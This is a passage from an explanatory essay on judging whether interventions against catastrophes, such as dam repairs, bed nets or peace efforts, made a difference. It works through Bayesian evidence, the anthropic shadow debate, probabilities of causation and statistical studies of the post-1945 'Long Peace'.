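Suppose that the works either cut the risk of failure from 10% to 9% or did nothing and left it at 10%. The likelihood ratios for "helped" against "did nothing" are:

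- if the dam stands: 0.91 / 0.90 ≈ 1.011
- if the dam fails: 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9

She then multiplies her odds by the ratio. If she began with a credence of 50% that the works helped, her odds were 1 to 1. If the dam stands, they become 1.011 to 1, a credence of 50.3%. If it fails, they become 0.9 to 1, or 47.4%, so her credence should fall by less than three percentage points even if the failure kills 20,000 people.

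How much she learns depends little on how sure she was at the start. Someone who was 90% sure that the works helped should be 90.1% sure after seeing the dam stand, and someone who was 10% sure should be 10.1% sure.

### How many dams it would take

To tell a 10% risk from a 9% risk by comparing dams, the evaluator would need far more than the 1,000 considered earlier. Statisticians usually plan such a comparison around two error rates. At a significance level of 5%, she would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if the works did nothing. With a power of 80%, she would detect a real fall from 10% to 9% four times in five. The number of dams she needs in each group is then approximately:

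n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)) / (p0 − p1)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two error rates. For the dam programme, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0819) / 0.0001, or about 13,500 dams in each group. She would have to follow 27,000 similar dams for the whole period, and even more if one flood could break several dams on the same river.

By the same formula, the net programme needs about 35,000 children in each group. This is more than the number of dams needed, because child deaths are rarer than dam failures in these examples and the difference in risk is smaller. The programme has enough children for both groups, with 100,000 in total, but the town has only one dam.

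Because the formula divides by the square of the difference in risk, detecting a small effect takes a very large sample. To tell a 10% risk of extinction from a 9.99% risk, an evaluator would need about 140 million worlds in each group.

### Larger changes in risk

One outcome can be good evidence if the claimed reduction in risk is large enough. Suppose the dam was in terrible condition, and the engineers claim to have cut its risk of failure from 90% to 10%. The dam is nine times as likely to stand if they are right (90%) as if they achieved nothing (10%). The evaluator's credence in their claim should therefore rise from 50% to 90% if the dam stands, and fall to 10% if it fails.

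| Claimed change in risk | Ratio if the dam stands | Credence, from 50% | Ratio if the dam fails | Credence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 9% | 1.01 | 50.3% | 0.90 | 47.4% |
| 10% to 0.1% | 1.11 | 52.6% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 50% to 25% | 1.50 | 60.0% | 0.50 | 33.3% |
| 90% to 10% | 9.00 | 90.0% | 0.11 | 10.0% |

The table shows an asymmetry between success and failure. When the dam stands, the ratio is (1 − p1) / (1 − p0), which cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p0). With an original risk of 10%, the limit is 1.11, even if the works eliminated the risk. A standing dam can double the odds that the works helped only if the original risk was at least 50%.

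When the dam fails, the ratio is p1 / p0, which has no such floor. Engineers who claim to have cut a 10% risk to 0.1% gain very little credibility if the dam stands, but lose nearly all of it if the dam fails. Engineers who claim only a cut to 9% lose little credibility even if the dam fails.

### The preparedness paradox

The ratio of 9 to 1 depends on the evaluator knowing that the original risk was 90%. In practice, people often disagree about the original risk, because a dam that was never going to fail would also be standing. To allow for this, she needs a third hypothesis, that the risk was 1% with or without the works.

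| Hypothesis | Risk with the works | Probability that the dam stands | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averted: the works cut a 90% risk to 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 33% | 45% |
| No effect: the risk stayed at 90%, and the town was lucky | 90% | 0.10 | 33% | 5% |
| Never in danger: the risk was always 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 33% | 50% |

To get the last column, divide each probability of standing by the sum of all three, 1.99. "Averted" is still nine times as probable as "no effect". But "never in danger" is now the most probable hypothesis of all, so the evaluator's credence that the works achieved anything is only 45%. (Even if they did cut the risk to 10%, it would be a further question whether this particular dam would otherwise have failed.)

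The preparedness paradox follows from these numbers. Successful preparations look unnecessary afterwards because the disaster never came. If one town strengthens a dangerous dam and another needlessly strengthens a sound one, both dams will usually still be standing years later. People likewise argued over whether the computer repairs made before the year 2000 had been needed.

People who start with different opinions can also both become more confident in them after the same outcome. Suppose a taxpayer starts with 80% credence in "never in danger" and 10% in each of the other two hypotheses. After the dam stands, his credence in "never in danger" rises to 89%. An engineer starts with 80% in "averted" and 10% in each of the others, and her credence in "averted" rises to 87%. Neither has made a mistake. Because the dam stood, both greatly lowered their credence in "no effect" and moved most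 of the difference to the hypothesis they already favoured.

The dam is only 1.1 times as likely to be standing if it was never in danger (0.99) as if the works averted a disaster (0.90). The taxpayer would therefore be wrong to say that the standing dam proves the warnings were false. Nearly all of his confidence comes from the opinion he started with.

They need evidence about the original risk to settle their disagreement. Suppose that an inspector found a bad leak before the works began, and that 80% of dams with a 90% risk have such a leak, compared with 5% of dams with a 1% risk. The leak is then 16 times as probable if the dam was dangerous. An evaluator who initially gave the three hypotheses equal credence would, after learning of the leak and seeing the dam stand, assign 85% to "averted", 9% to "no effect" and 6% to "never in danger". She learns far more about the original risk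 from the inspection than from seeing whether the dam fails.

### Failures that leave no observers

If a policy's failure would kill everyone, survivors can wrongly conclude that the policy worked. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short blog post, gives an example with two civilisations, one that searches for asteroids and deflects them and one that does nothing. If the second civilisation survives, its people conclude that doing nothing worked, but if an asteroid destroys it, nobody is left to conclude otherwise. The post concludes that people should be highly sceptical of neglecting existential risks, because those who neglect them can never observe that policy fail.

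Researchers have long disputed whether survivors of past catastrophes should discount their own survival as evidence of low risk. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected to treating the Earth's long survival as evidence that cosmic disasters are rare, because no observer could have found anything else. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) presented a similar concern in a small model, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom developed it in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The "anthropic shadow" is the set of catastrophes that people cannot find in their past because those catastrophes would have prevented them from existing.

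The model has two probabilities. P is the probability that a catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, occurs in some period of the past, and Q is the probability that humanity survives it. Suppose that P is 50% and Q is 10%. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption and keep their observers. The other 500 have one, and observers survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have an eruption in their past, or one in 11. In general, the proportion is:

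PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Survivors who took one in 11 as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues call this factor the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that we should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates of the probability of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

They apply the argument to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, to the extent that people estimate how often these occur from traces on the Earth. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the danger of a collision with a passing star by counting nearby stars, and this estimate doesn't depend on the Earth having escaped such a collision.

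Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators should be safe because cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with more energy than any accelerator could produce in the near future, and both have survived this for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to record it, so the Earth's survival provides no reassurance.

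### The case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake and that survivors can use their history in the ordinary way. His example is a series of generations on Earth. Before each generation there is an unknown chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known probability Q. Jack belongs to a late generation and finds that eruptions came before a certain fraction of the generations so far, and that life survived them all. Thomas claims that Jack should be confident that P is close to this fraction if the record is long enough. He argues for this by comparing Jack with people in three other situations.

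He begins with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out how likely it is to land heads. By ordinary statistics, Jacob's results are most probable if the chance of heads equals the fraction of flips that landed heads, and with enough flips he should be confident that the true chance is close to that fraction.

Thomas then gives Jacob a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. The dog stays quiet after each heads with probability q, and this time it never barks. If there were k heads, the probability of complete silence was q^k, whether or not the coin was fair. So once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. In this analogy, heads stands for an eruption and a bark for a fatal eruption.

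In the next case, Jill studies the Earth's geological record from Mars, where no eruption on Earth can harm her. Her situation differs from Jacob's because eruptions affect how many people ever live. Thomas thinks this difference should not matter and that Jill, like Jacob, should match her credence to the known chances. He admits that this premise is controversial. If someone doesn't know which person she is, learning her identity is evidence for a world with few people, because she was more likely to be that person if there were fewer candidates. Some philosophers would therefore match her credences to the chances before she learns who she is, which can leave them different from the chances afterwards. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how a coin toss will eventually affect the size of the population.

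Finally, he compares Jill with Jack. They can share all their evidence about the Earth, including the number of eruptions and Jack's survival. The only evidence they can't share is which person each of them is. Given the shared evidence, each was equally likely to turn out to be either person, whatever the value of P. So if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past and Jill could have, but they have to reason from the evidence they actually have.

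Suppose, similarly, that one evaluator lives below the dam and another in the next valley, and both have read the same engineering reports. If the dam stands, it would be strange for the evaluator in the next valley to become 90% confident that the intervention greatly reduced the risk while her colleague stays at 50% because he would have drowned if the dam had failed.

### Where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong

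Jack knows how many eruptions there were and wants to find P. The figure of 5.5 correctly answers a different question. If he already knew that P was 50% and that no eruption had been fatal, he should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in 11.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose, for example, that P is either 1/2 or 1/11, that Q is 10%, and that Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods.

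- The probability that life survives all 11 periods is 0.14% if P is 1/2 and 39% if P is 1/11. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Among histories in which life survives, the probability of exactly one eruption is 39% if P is 1/2 and 9.9% if P is 1/11. The count therefore favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 281 / 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

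Jack would get the same 72 to 1 if he treated the eruptions as coin tosses and ignored the danger of extinction. Thomas argues that his opponents notice that survivors will find few eruptions, but forget that survival is strong evidence for a low rate. He compares this to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor looks at a patient's test result and forgets how common the disease is.

The shadow differs from ordinary selection bias, though the resemblance may make it seem convincing. A net with six-inch holes will catch no small fish, and this is no evidence that the pond has none. But the size of the holes usually has nothing to do with which fish are in the pond, whereas humanity's survival was more probable if fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas makes the same point about a researcher who looks for centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little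 evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. It would be good evidence if he had chosen the same people at random when they were young and they had all lived to 100.

Thomas finds a similar error in two estimates of natural risks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall started from humanity's age of about 200,000 years. That age is a million times more probable if the annual risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. They worried that this comparison might mislead if a species needs a long time to become able to study its own past. In the most extreme version of their correction, humanity's survival so far would be no evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that people discovered how long humanity has survived, so they should count it as evidence, and that the original comparison therefore stands.

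Correcting for the shadow makes less difference to Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate. They used the date of the Earth's formation to try to avoid relying on its survival. If events that sterilise whole regions of space were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than the Earth. They concluded that such events are, on average, at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas calculates that the ordinary method would give at least 4.5 billion years.

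### Objections and replies

Philosophers had already debated similar reasoning using the case of a prisoner facing a firing squad. A dozen expert marksmen fire and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but it still seems reasonable for him to suspect that they missed on purpose. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) uses such cases against Elliott Sober, who had argued that an observation selection effect spoils the inference from a life-friendly universe to a designer. The article argues that Sober's view would also rule out plainly correct inferences, because it treats the wrong information as background. If the prisoner takes his survival for granted before he compares the hypotheses, he can't use it as evidence to decide between them.

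Not everyone accepts the comparison. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument* defends the reply that observers can only find themselves in a universe that permits them, but treats this as a logical truth, not a selection effect. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues instead that selection problems have the same structure whether or not they involve observers, which supports Thomas's use of a dog and a coin.

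Lukas Finnveden made the most specific objection to Thomas, in the comments on Rose's (2024) forum post of the same title as the paper. The objection depends on how a person should reason about her place among all observers. On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if someone had first picked a possible world according to its probability and then picked her at random from the people in it. Finnveden found that this can bring back some of the shadow if there are several inhabited planets.

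In his example, a planet's risk of catastrophe between two periods is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and an observer finds herself alive in the second period. Ordinary updating lowers her credence in the 50% risk from a half to 36%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36. The self-sampling assumption gives the same answer if there is only one planet. If there are two planets with the same unknown risk, her credence falls only to 38.5%, and with a very large number of such planets it falls only to about 41%.

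The economist Philip Trammell replied that the difference is a remnant of the doomsday argument, which uses people's place in history to argue that humanity's future is probably short. A full anthropic shadow would leave her credence at 50%, which would require her to compare herself only with people living in the same period. Trammell did not think anyone had argued for such a rule. Finnveden found this persuasive. He added that the 2010 paper had not defended such a rule either, and doubted that shadows of any significant size are real.

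The objection does show that Thomas needs his controversial premise about chances and population size. But even people who reject that premise in favor of the self-sampling assumption get only a small correction in this example, far less than a factor of 5.5.

### What the dispute changes for an evaluator

Ćirković and colleagues were estimating natural risks, but the same reasoning would affect the evaluation of an intervention. Suppose a programme's organisers claim that it cut the risk of human extinction from 90% to 10%. If an evaluator counts survival as evidence, it favours their claim over "no effect" by 9 to 1. If she first takes it as given that an evaluator exists, survival has a probability of 100% under both hypotheses, so the ratio becomes 1 to 1 and survival gives her no evidence about whether the programme worked.

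With the three hypotheses from the preparedness paradox, her view of the future would change as well. Counting survival as evidence leaves her with 45% on "averted", 5% on "no effect" and 50% on "never in danger". If the risks stay the same in the next period, her probability of extinction is:

0.45 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.01 ≈ 10%

If she refuses to count survival as evidence, her credences stay at a third each, and her probability of perishing in the second period is about 34%. Among 3,000 hypothetical worlds, with 1,000 of each kind, about 1,990 would survive the first period, and about 190 of those would perish in the second. Evaluators in the surviving worlds would therefore be far too pessimistic if they all said 34%, since the actual share is close to 10%.

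The dispute hardly matters when the change in risk is small. Suppose a programme claims to have cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, and an evaluator initially gives that claim a 50% chance of being true. If she counts survival as evidence, her estimate rises to 50.3%. If she doesn't, it stays at 50%. For a claimed cut from 10% to 9.99%, survival would raise her estimate to only 50.003%.

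## Whether the intervention changed what happened

Suppose the evaluator learns that the engineers were right and the works lowered the risk of failure from 10% to 9%. The dam has not failed, and the townspeople ask her whether the works saved them. She still can't tell, because a dam with a 10% risk of failing would probably have stood without them.

She can try to estimate the probability that the works prevented the dam from failing. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. Their main example is a patient who took a drug and died. When a catastrophe did not occur, the event to explain is its absence, so for the dam, the probability of necessity is the probability that it would have failed without the works, given that the engineers did the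 works and the dam stood.

### Four kinds of dam

Imagine 1,000 dams just like this one. Each belongs to one of four kinds, depending on what it would do with the works and without them:

- safe: it stands either way
- saved: it stands with the works but would fail without them
- ruined: it fails with the works but would stand without them
- doomed: it fails either way

With the works, 910 dams stand, so the safe and saved dams add up to 910. Without the works, 900 stand, so the safe and ruined dams add up to 900. There are therefore always ten more saved dams than ruined ones.

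If the works could never cause a failure, no dam is ruined and exactly ten are saved. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Of the 910 dams standing after the works, ten owe it to the works, which is 1.1%. In general:

probability of necessity = (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)

But drilling can weaken foundations, so the evaluator may not want to assume that the works were harmless. In that case she can only find bounds. There must be at least ten saved dams, because the number of ruined dams can't be negative. There can be at most 100, because only 100 dams would fail without the works. The probability of necessity is therefore between 10/910 and 100/910, or between 1.1% and 11%:

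(p0 − p1) / (1 − p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ p0 / (1 − p1)

This assumes that the works lowered the risk overall. If the upper bound comes out above 100%, it is set to 100%. Tian and Pearl showed that nobody can narrow these bounds without further data or assumptions.

| Out of 1,000 dams | Works never do harm | The two outcomes are independent | As many rescues as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
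| Safe | 900 | 819 | 810 |
| Saved | 10 | 91 | 100 |
| Ruined | 0 | 81 | 90 |
| Doomed | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| Standing with the works | 910 | 910 | 910 |
| Standing without the works | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Probability of necessity | 1.1% | 10% | 11% |

### Programmes that work and make no difference

The dam programme most probably made no difference to the outcome, even though it did what the engineers claimed. The probability that the dam would have stood without the works is 98.9% if the works could do no harm, and at least 89% if they could.

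If the works had reduced the risk by more, from 90% to 10%, the formula would give 0.8 / 0.9, or an 89% probability that they saved the town. The original risk matters most, since engineers who eliminate a 10% risk have only a 10% probability of having saved the town.

Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often held someone responsible for a harm if it was more than twice as probable with the cause as without it. The probability of necessity, meaning the probability that the harm would not have happened without the cause, is then above 50%. If a town applied the same standard to credit for preventing harm, and the works could not cause harm themselves, the engineers would need an original risk above 50%. Even if they reduced a 40% risk to zero, they could not claim that they had probably prevented the harm.

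The dam programme still saves 200 lives in expectation. If the works never do harm, they have a 1% chance of saving 20,000 people. Once the dam has stood, that chance rises slightly to 1.1%, which raises the expected number of lives saved to 220.

If the two outcomes are independent, as in the middle column of the table, the works look much more dramatic. A standing dam then has a 10% probability of owing its survival to them, which comes to 2,000 lives in expectation. But if the dam fails, there is a 90% probability that it would have stood without the works, so they cost 18,000 lives in expectation. Averaging over both outcomes gives the same 200:

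0.91 × 2,000 − 0.09 × 18,000 = 200

A council that wants to save as many lives as possible therefore doesn't need to know how many dams are saved and how many ruined. (Whether a low probability of mattering should deter it is a separate, ethical question.)

### Why data on averages cannot settle it

Studying more dams would not help the evaluator choose between the columns. With the 27,000 dams from the earlier calculation, she could estimate how many stand with the works and how many stand without them, but those two rows are the same in every column. The columns differ in how they pair outcomes without the works to outcomes with them, and she never sees both outcomes for the same dam.

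Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* that data can refute the assumption of no harm but can't confirm it. If strengthened dams failed more often than similar unstrengthened dams, the strengthening must have caused some failures. If they failed less often, the strengthening might still have caused some failures while preventing more.

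The net programme has the same problem, since equal death counts could result from different numbers of children saved and harmed. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) give an invented example about a scarce vaccine in *Causes of Effects*. Among people over sixty, 57% survive with the vaccine and 37% without it, so the proportion who would survive only if vaccinated could be anywhere from 20% to 57%. Among younger people, 55% survive with it and 45% without it, so the proportion is between 10% and 55%. The vaccine might therefore save a larger proportion of younger people than of older people.

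Mueller and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which group should get the vaccine first. But a health service that only wants to minimise deaths can ignore how many individuals the vaccine helps and how many it harms. Whatever those numbers are, every 100 doses would prevent a net 20 deaths among older people and 10 among younger people.

Different kinds of data can sometimes narrow the bounds. In Tian and Pearl's invented drug example, a randomised trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 14 without it. Based on the trial alone, and assuming the drug never prevents a death, the probability that it killed a patient who took it and died is only 2/16, or 12.5%.

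Outside the trial, half of all patients choose to take the drug. Two per 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who avoid it. The deaths among people who avoid the drug amount to 14 per 1,000 of *all* patients. According to the trial, 14 per 1,000 would also die if nobody took the drug. The people who avoid it account for all of these deaths, so none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it. For those who took the drug and died, the probability of necessity is therefore 100%.

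This reasoning needs both a trial and records of what many patients chose, and the town has only one dam. The evaluator would do better to find out how the works could have mattered. Suppose that the dam can fail only in a great flood, which has a 10% probability. In such a flood, the old dam would certainly fail, and the strengthened dam would have a 10% chance of standing. If the dam stood and a river gauge shows that a great flood came, the works saved the town. If no such flood came, they changed nothing. The figure of 1.1% applies only if the evaluator hasn't looked at the gauge.

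### Whether there is a fact to find

So far, we have assumed that each dam belongs to a definite kind, even if nobody can tell which. This assumption is natural if the world is deterministic. For Pearl, the probabilities reflect ignorance of background conditions that determine what would happen with or without the intervention. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that this view does not hold in quantum mechanics, where the indeterminism is intrinsic. If a dam's survival is partly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about whether it would have survived without the works.

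David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the most popular philosophical account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it compares the actual world with other possible worlds. The claim that the dam would have failed without the works is true if the dam fails in all the closest worlds where the works were not done. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world.

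If failure is a matter of chance, though, the dam may stand in some of the closest worlds and fail in others. Lewis allows such ties, so on his account "the dam would have failed without the works" and "the dam would have stood without the works" would both be false. Stalnaker assumes a single closest world, but if nothing determines which world that is, it is indeterminate whether the dam would have failed.

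Suppose nobody ever flips a certain fair coin. Most people would put the probability that it would have landed heads, if flipped, at 50%. Stricter theories put it at 0%, because they count the statement as true only if flipping the coin would guarantee heads. The encyclopedia raises this as a problem for those theories, and Lewis's account seems to give the same result when there are ties. By the same reasoning, works that cut a purely chancy risk from 90% to 10% would have a 0% probability of having saved the town. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to look for another way of assigning probabilities to counterfactuals.

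The statistician Philip Dawid rejects many counterfactuals. He argues that Pearl's method often has to add hidden variables that correspond to nothing real, and that counterfactuals are meaningless in such cases. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise that accepts that some outcomes have no hidden determining cause but still assigns probabilities to what would have happened. This builds on Beckers (2024), *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, which dropped the assumption that the actual world fixes a unique result for every change someone might have made.

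In the newer proposal, the outcomes with and without the intervention are independent if a model includes every relevant cause and only chance remains. Knowing that a dam stood with the works then doesn't raise the probability that it would have stood without them. If the works were the only relevant cause, the probability of necessity would be p0, or 10%.

But a flood would threaten the dam with or without the works. If the evaluator adds the great flood from the earlier example to her model, the answer falls from 10% to 1.1%, because the works could only have mattered if the flood came. Leaving out this one shared cause makes the answer about nine times higher. Beckers concedes that the method is useful only where people can establish that a model is complete, mainly for things they have built themselves, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. People built the dam, but not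 the rock under it or the river behind it, and nobody has a complete model of the causes of human extinction.

### Explaining events without counterfactuals

An evaluator could give up on counterfactuals and use only interventional probabilities, which describe how often an outcome follows when someone brings a cause about. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, take this approach to explaining things like technical failures and stock market crashes. They score a cause by how much it raises the probability of the event on a logarithmic scale:

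score = 1 − log P(event, if someone brings about the cause) / log P(event)

Suppose a town floods only if heavy rain falls, which has a probability of one in ten, and a gate jams, which has an independent probability of one in 1,000. A flood then has a probability of one in 10,000. Heavy rain raises this to one in 1,000, for a score of 25%, while a jammed gate raises it to one in ten, for a score of 75%. After a flood, we can say that the town would have stayed dry had either cause been absent. Haghighat and Janzing prefer the interventional measure because heavy rain makes no difference in the vast majority of cases. They want explanations that apply to a good share of cases and that data can easily refute.

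These are good reasons for someone who looks after many dams. They also support concentrating on the interventional probabilities p0 and p1. With enough similar dams, an evaluator could refute the claim that the works cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but failure rates alone could never refute the claim that the works saved this particular town. The reasons are weaker for a single shared risk, because the townspeople are asking about their own dam and humanity has no other cases that an explanation could apply to.

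Haghighat and Janzing don't think their approach loses much, because if an event is rare, a cause with a reasonable score was probably necessary for it. Suppose an event has an overall probability of 0.67%, and a cause raises it to 1.83%. If the cause and the event both occur, the probability that the cause was necessary is at least 63%. Other causes could have produced the event, but they are rare too, so probably none was present.

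Evaluators can often blame a disaster on something that made it much more likely. If a saboteur raises a dam's risk of failure from 0.1% to 10% and the dam fails, the probability that it would otherwise have stood is at least 99%. Climate scientists ask a similar question about the causes of heatwaves. But evaluators can seldom credit a programme with a disaster's absence, because disasters are usually absent anyway, and most dams stand without any special cause.

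### Which worlds the intervention saves

The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on how the future would go afterward. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Philip Trammell points out that an intervention matters only in worlds that were heading for catastrophe, and whatever was driving them there may also make their futures better or worse than average.

His main example is war. People may become steadily more peaceful, or violence may be so deeply rooted in human psychology that world wars will keep breaking out. Preventing a war that would have ended humanity mostly saves violent worlds, while deflecting an asteroid saves both peaceful and violent ones.

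To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the two kinds of world are equally likely. War has a 20% probability of ending a violent world and a 2% probability of ending a peaceful one, and a peace programme halves both risks. It then saves 10% of violent worlds and 1% of peaceful ones, so ten out of every 11 worlds it saves are violent. If a peaceful future is worth 100 units and a violent future 20, the futures saved by the peace programme are worth about 27 on average:

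(10 × 20 + 1 × 100) / 11 ≈ 27

Futures saved by an asteroid programme are worth 60 on average. If violent futures are so full of suffering that they are worth −20, the averages become −9 for the peace programme and 40 for the asteroid programme. Preventing war would then do more harm than good. Trammell compares the risk of war in this case to a "fuse" that turns off the lights before the house burns down. Someone who accepted all these assumptions might fund asteroid deflection and oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear war.

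The calculation above uses only the change in risk within each kind of world, so it avoids the pairing problem and works even if there is no fact about which worlds the programme saved. It also doesn't require imagining exactly the worlds in which one's own contribution is pivotal, which one reader found "a bit fishy". The same kind of selection occurs with bed nets and dams. Children whom the nets save are probably frailer than average, and a dam that needed the works to survive may be the first to fail in the next flood.

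Other readers doubted that the catastrophe reveals much about the future. One argued that the long-run value of the future depends mainly on general considerations, such as people's tendency to seek what makes them happier. Trammell agreed that this might be right, but thought someone would have to show it. Another reader objected that a leader's decision to start a nuclear war might reflect that leader's character or situation, and so be poor evidence about how people will behave over the following centuries. If so, the value of the saved worlds would be closer to the average.

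A third reader pointed out that nuclear war could start by accident, which wouldn't show that people are violent. Trammell replied that the Nuclear Threat Initiative would still disproportionately save violent worlds if any of its work prevented deliberate war. But he conceded that much of its work should also prevent accidents, so it might not differ much from asteroid deflection.

The argument can also favour an intervention. If people become more compassionate, wars should become less likely, so efforts to encourage compassion would lower the risk mainly in worlds where they succeed. Trammell thought such efforts would therefore tend to save good worlds.

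A success can also be evidence about which dangers remain. If a programme against bioterrorism prevented human extinction, somebody was willing and able to cause it. One reader suggested that it might then be better to fund defences against malicious people using any technology than to concentrate on current biological techniques. Another reader had often used Trammell's reasoning to compare programmes, but wasn't sure that it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

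## Substitutes for a control group: earlier periods, other places and models

Without an identical dam that was left unstrengthened, an evaluator can still compare the strengthened dam with its own past, with unstrengthened dams elsewhere, or with an engineer's calculation of how the old structure would have performed in the same weather. Any of these substitutes can mislead her if it differs from the identical dam in a way that affects the risk of failure. Researchers have tried all three on dangers much bigger than a burst dam.

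### Great wars before and after 1945

The Second World War caused more than 16 million battle deaths, far more than any war since. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the four decades after it the "Long Peace". As Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel explain in *After the Hemoclysm*, he meant that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided an all-out war despite many provocations, not that all wars had stopped. Many people worked to prevent a war between the two countries, and if the risk fell, they may deserve some of the credit.

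*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tests whether the post-war record differs from what a stationary model would produce, meaning a model in which the rules that generate wars never change. Clauset, a computer scientist, used the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He took the model's rules from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English polymath who studied wars in the mid-twentieth century. In the model, a new war is equally likely to start in any year, and the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which most wars are small and a very few are enormous.

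Power laws make it hard to recognise a trend. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as their real heights. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people could pass only short people for a very long time and wrongly conclude that there were no more giants.

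Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. The last column of the table applies each period's rate to 64 years, the length of the post-war period in his data.

| Period in which the war began | Large wars | One every | Expected in 64 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years | 6.3 |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 24 |
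| 1823–1939 (both of the above) | 19 | 6.2 years | 10.4 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years | 5 |

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the 95 real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, so any trend in size arose by chance. About 62% of these histories contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a burst of violence as bad as that of 1914–1939. Clauset calculated that, if large wars continue at the post-war pace, the peace will have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, meaning that it has fewer large wars than 95% of simulated histories. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would reach that point only a few decades sooner.

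Clauset's papers conclude that the risk of war may have changed, but probably not dramatically. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* quotes him making a stronger claim, that, statistically speaking, efforts to create peace "have not changed the frequency of war".

A test of this kind could easily miss a large change. At the rate of 1823–1939, we should expect 10.4 large wars in the following 64 years, and a conventional test would reject "no change" only if there were four or fewer. If diplomats had cut the rate in half, the probability of four or fewer large wars would be only about 41%, so the test would probably fail to detect their success.

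The figure of 62% also applies to a very broad question, whether so quiet a stretch turns up anywhere in 181 years. Someone who had picked out 1940 in advance would look only at the last 64 years. If each of the 24 large wars was equally likely to begin in any year, the probability that five or fewer would begin in those 64 years is about 10%. But people picked out 1940 because they had already noticed the long peace, which is a reason to take the broader question seriously.

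The choice of earlier period matters even more. If we treat the earlier rates as exact, five large wars in the post-war period are about 5.6 times as probable if the rate halved from its 1823–1939 level as if it stayed the same, which is fairly good evidence of a fall. But if we leave out the years from 1914, which include the start of both world wars, and compare the post-war period only with 1823–1913, five large wars are about 1.4 times as probable if the rate stayed the same as if it halved.

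### Why other researchers find a decline

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) analysed the same list of 95 wars and found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. They looked for a change-point, the place in a series where the numbers start to come from a different distribution. In outline, they tried each possible break in turn, fitted one distribution of war sizes to the wars before it and another to the wars after it, and picked the break at which the two together made the real sizes most probable. They then used simulations to estimate how uncertain that date is.

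In her doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales*, Cunen (2018) describes how she and her colleagues measured the size of the change. They compared the 75th percentile of battle deaths before and after the break and found a significant difference. The date of the break was much less certain. The group's first analysis had pointed to 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

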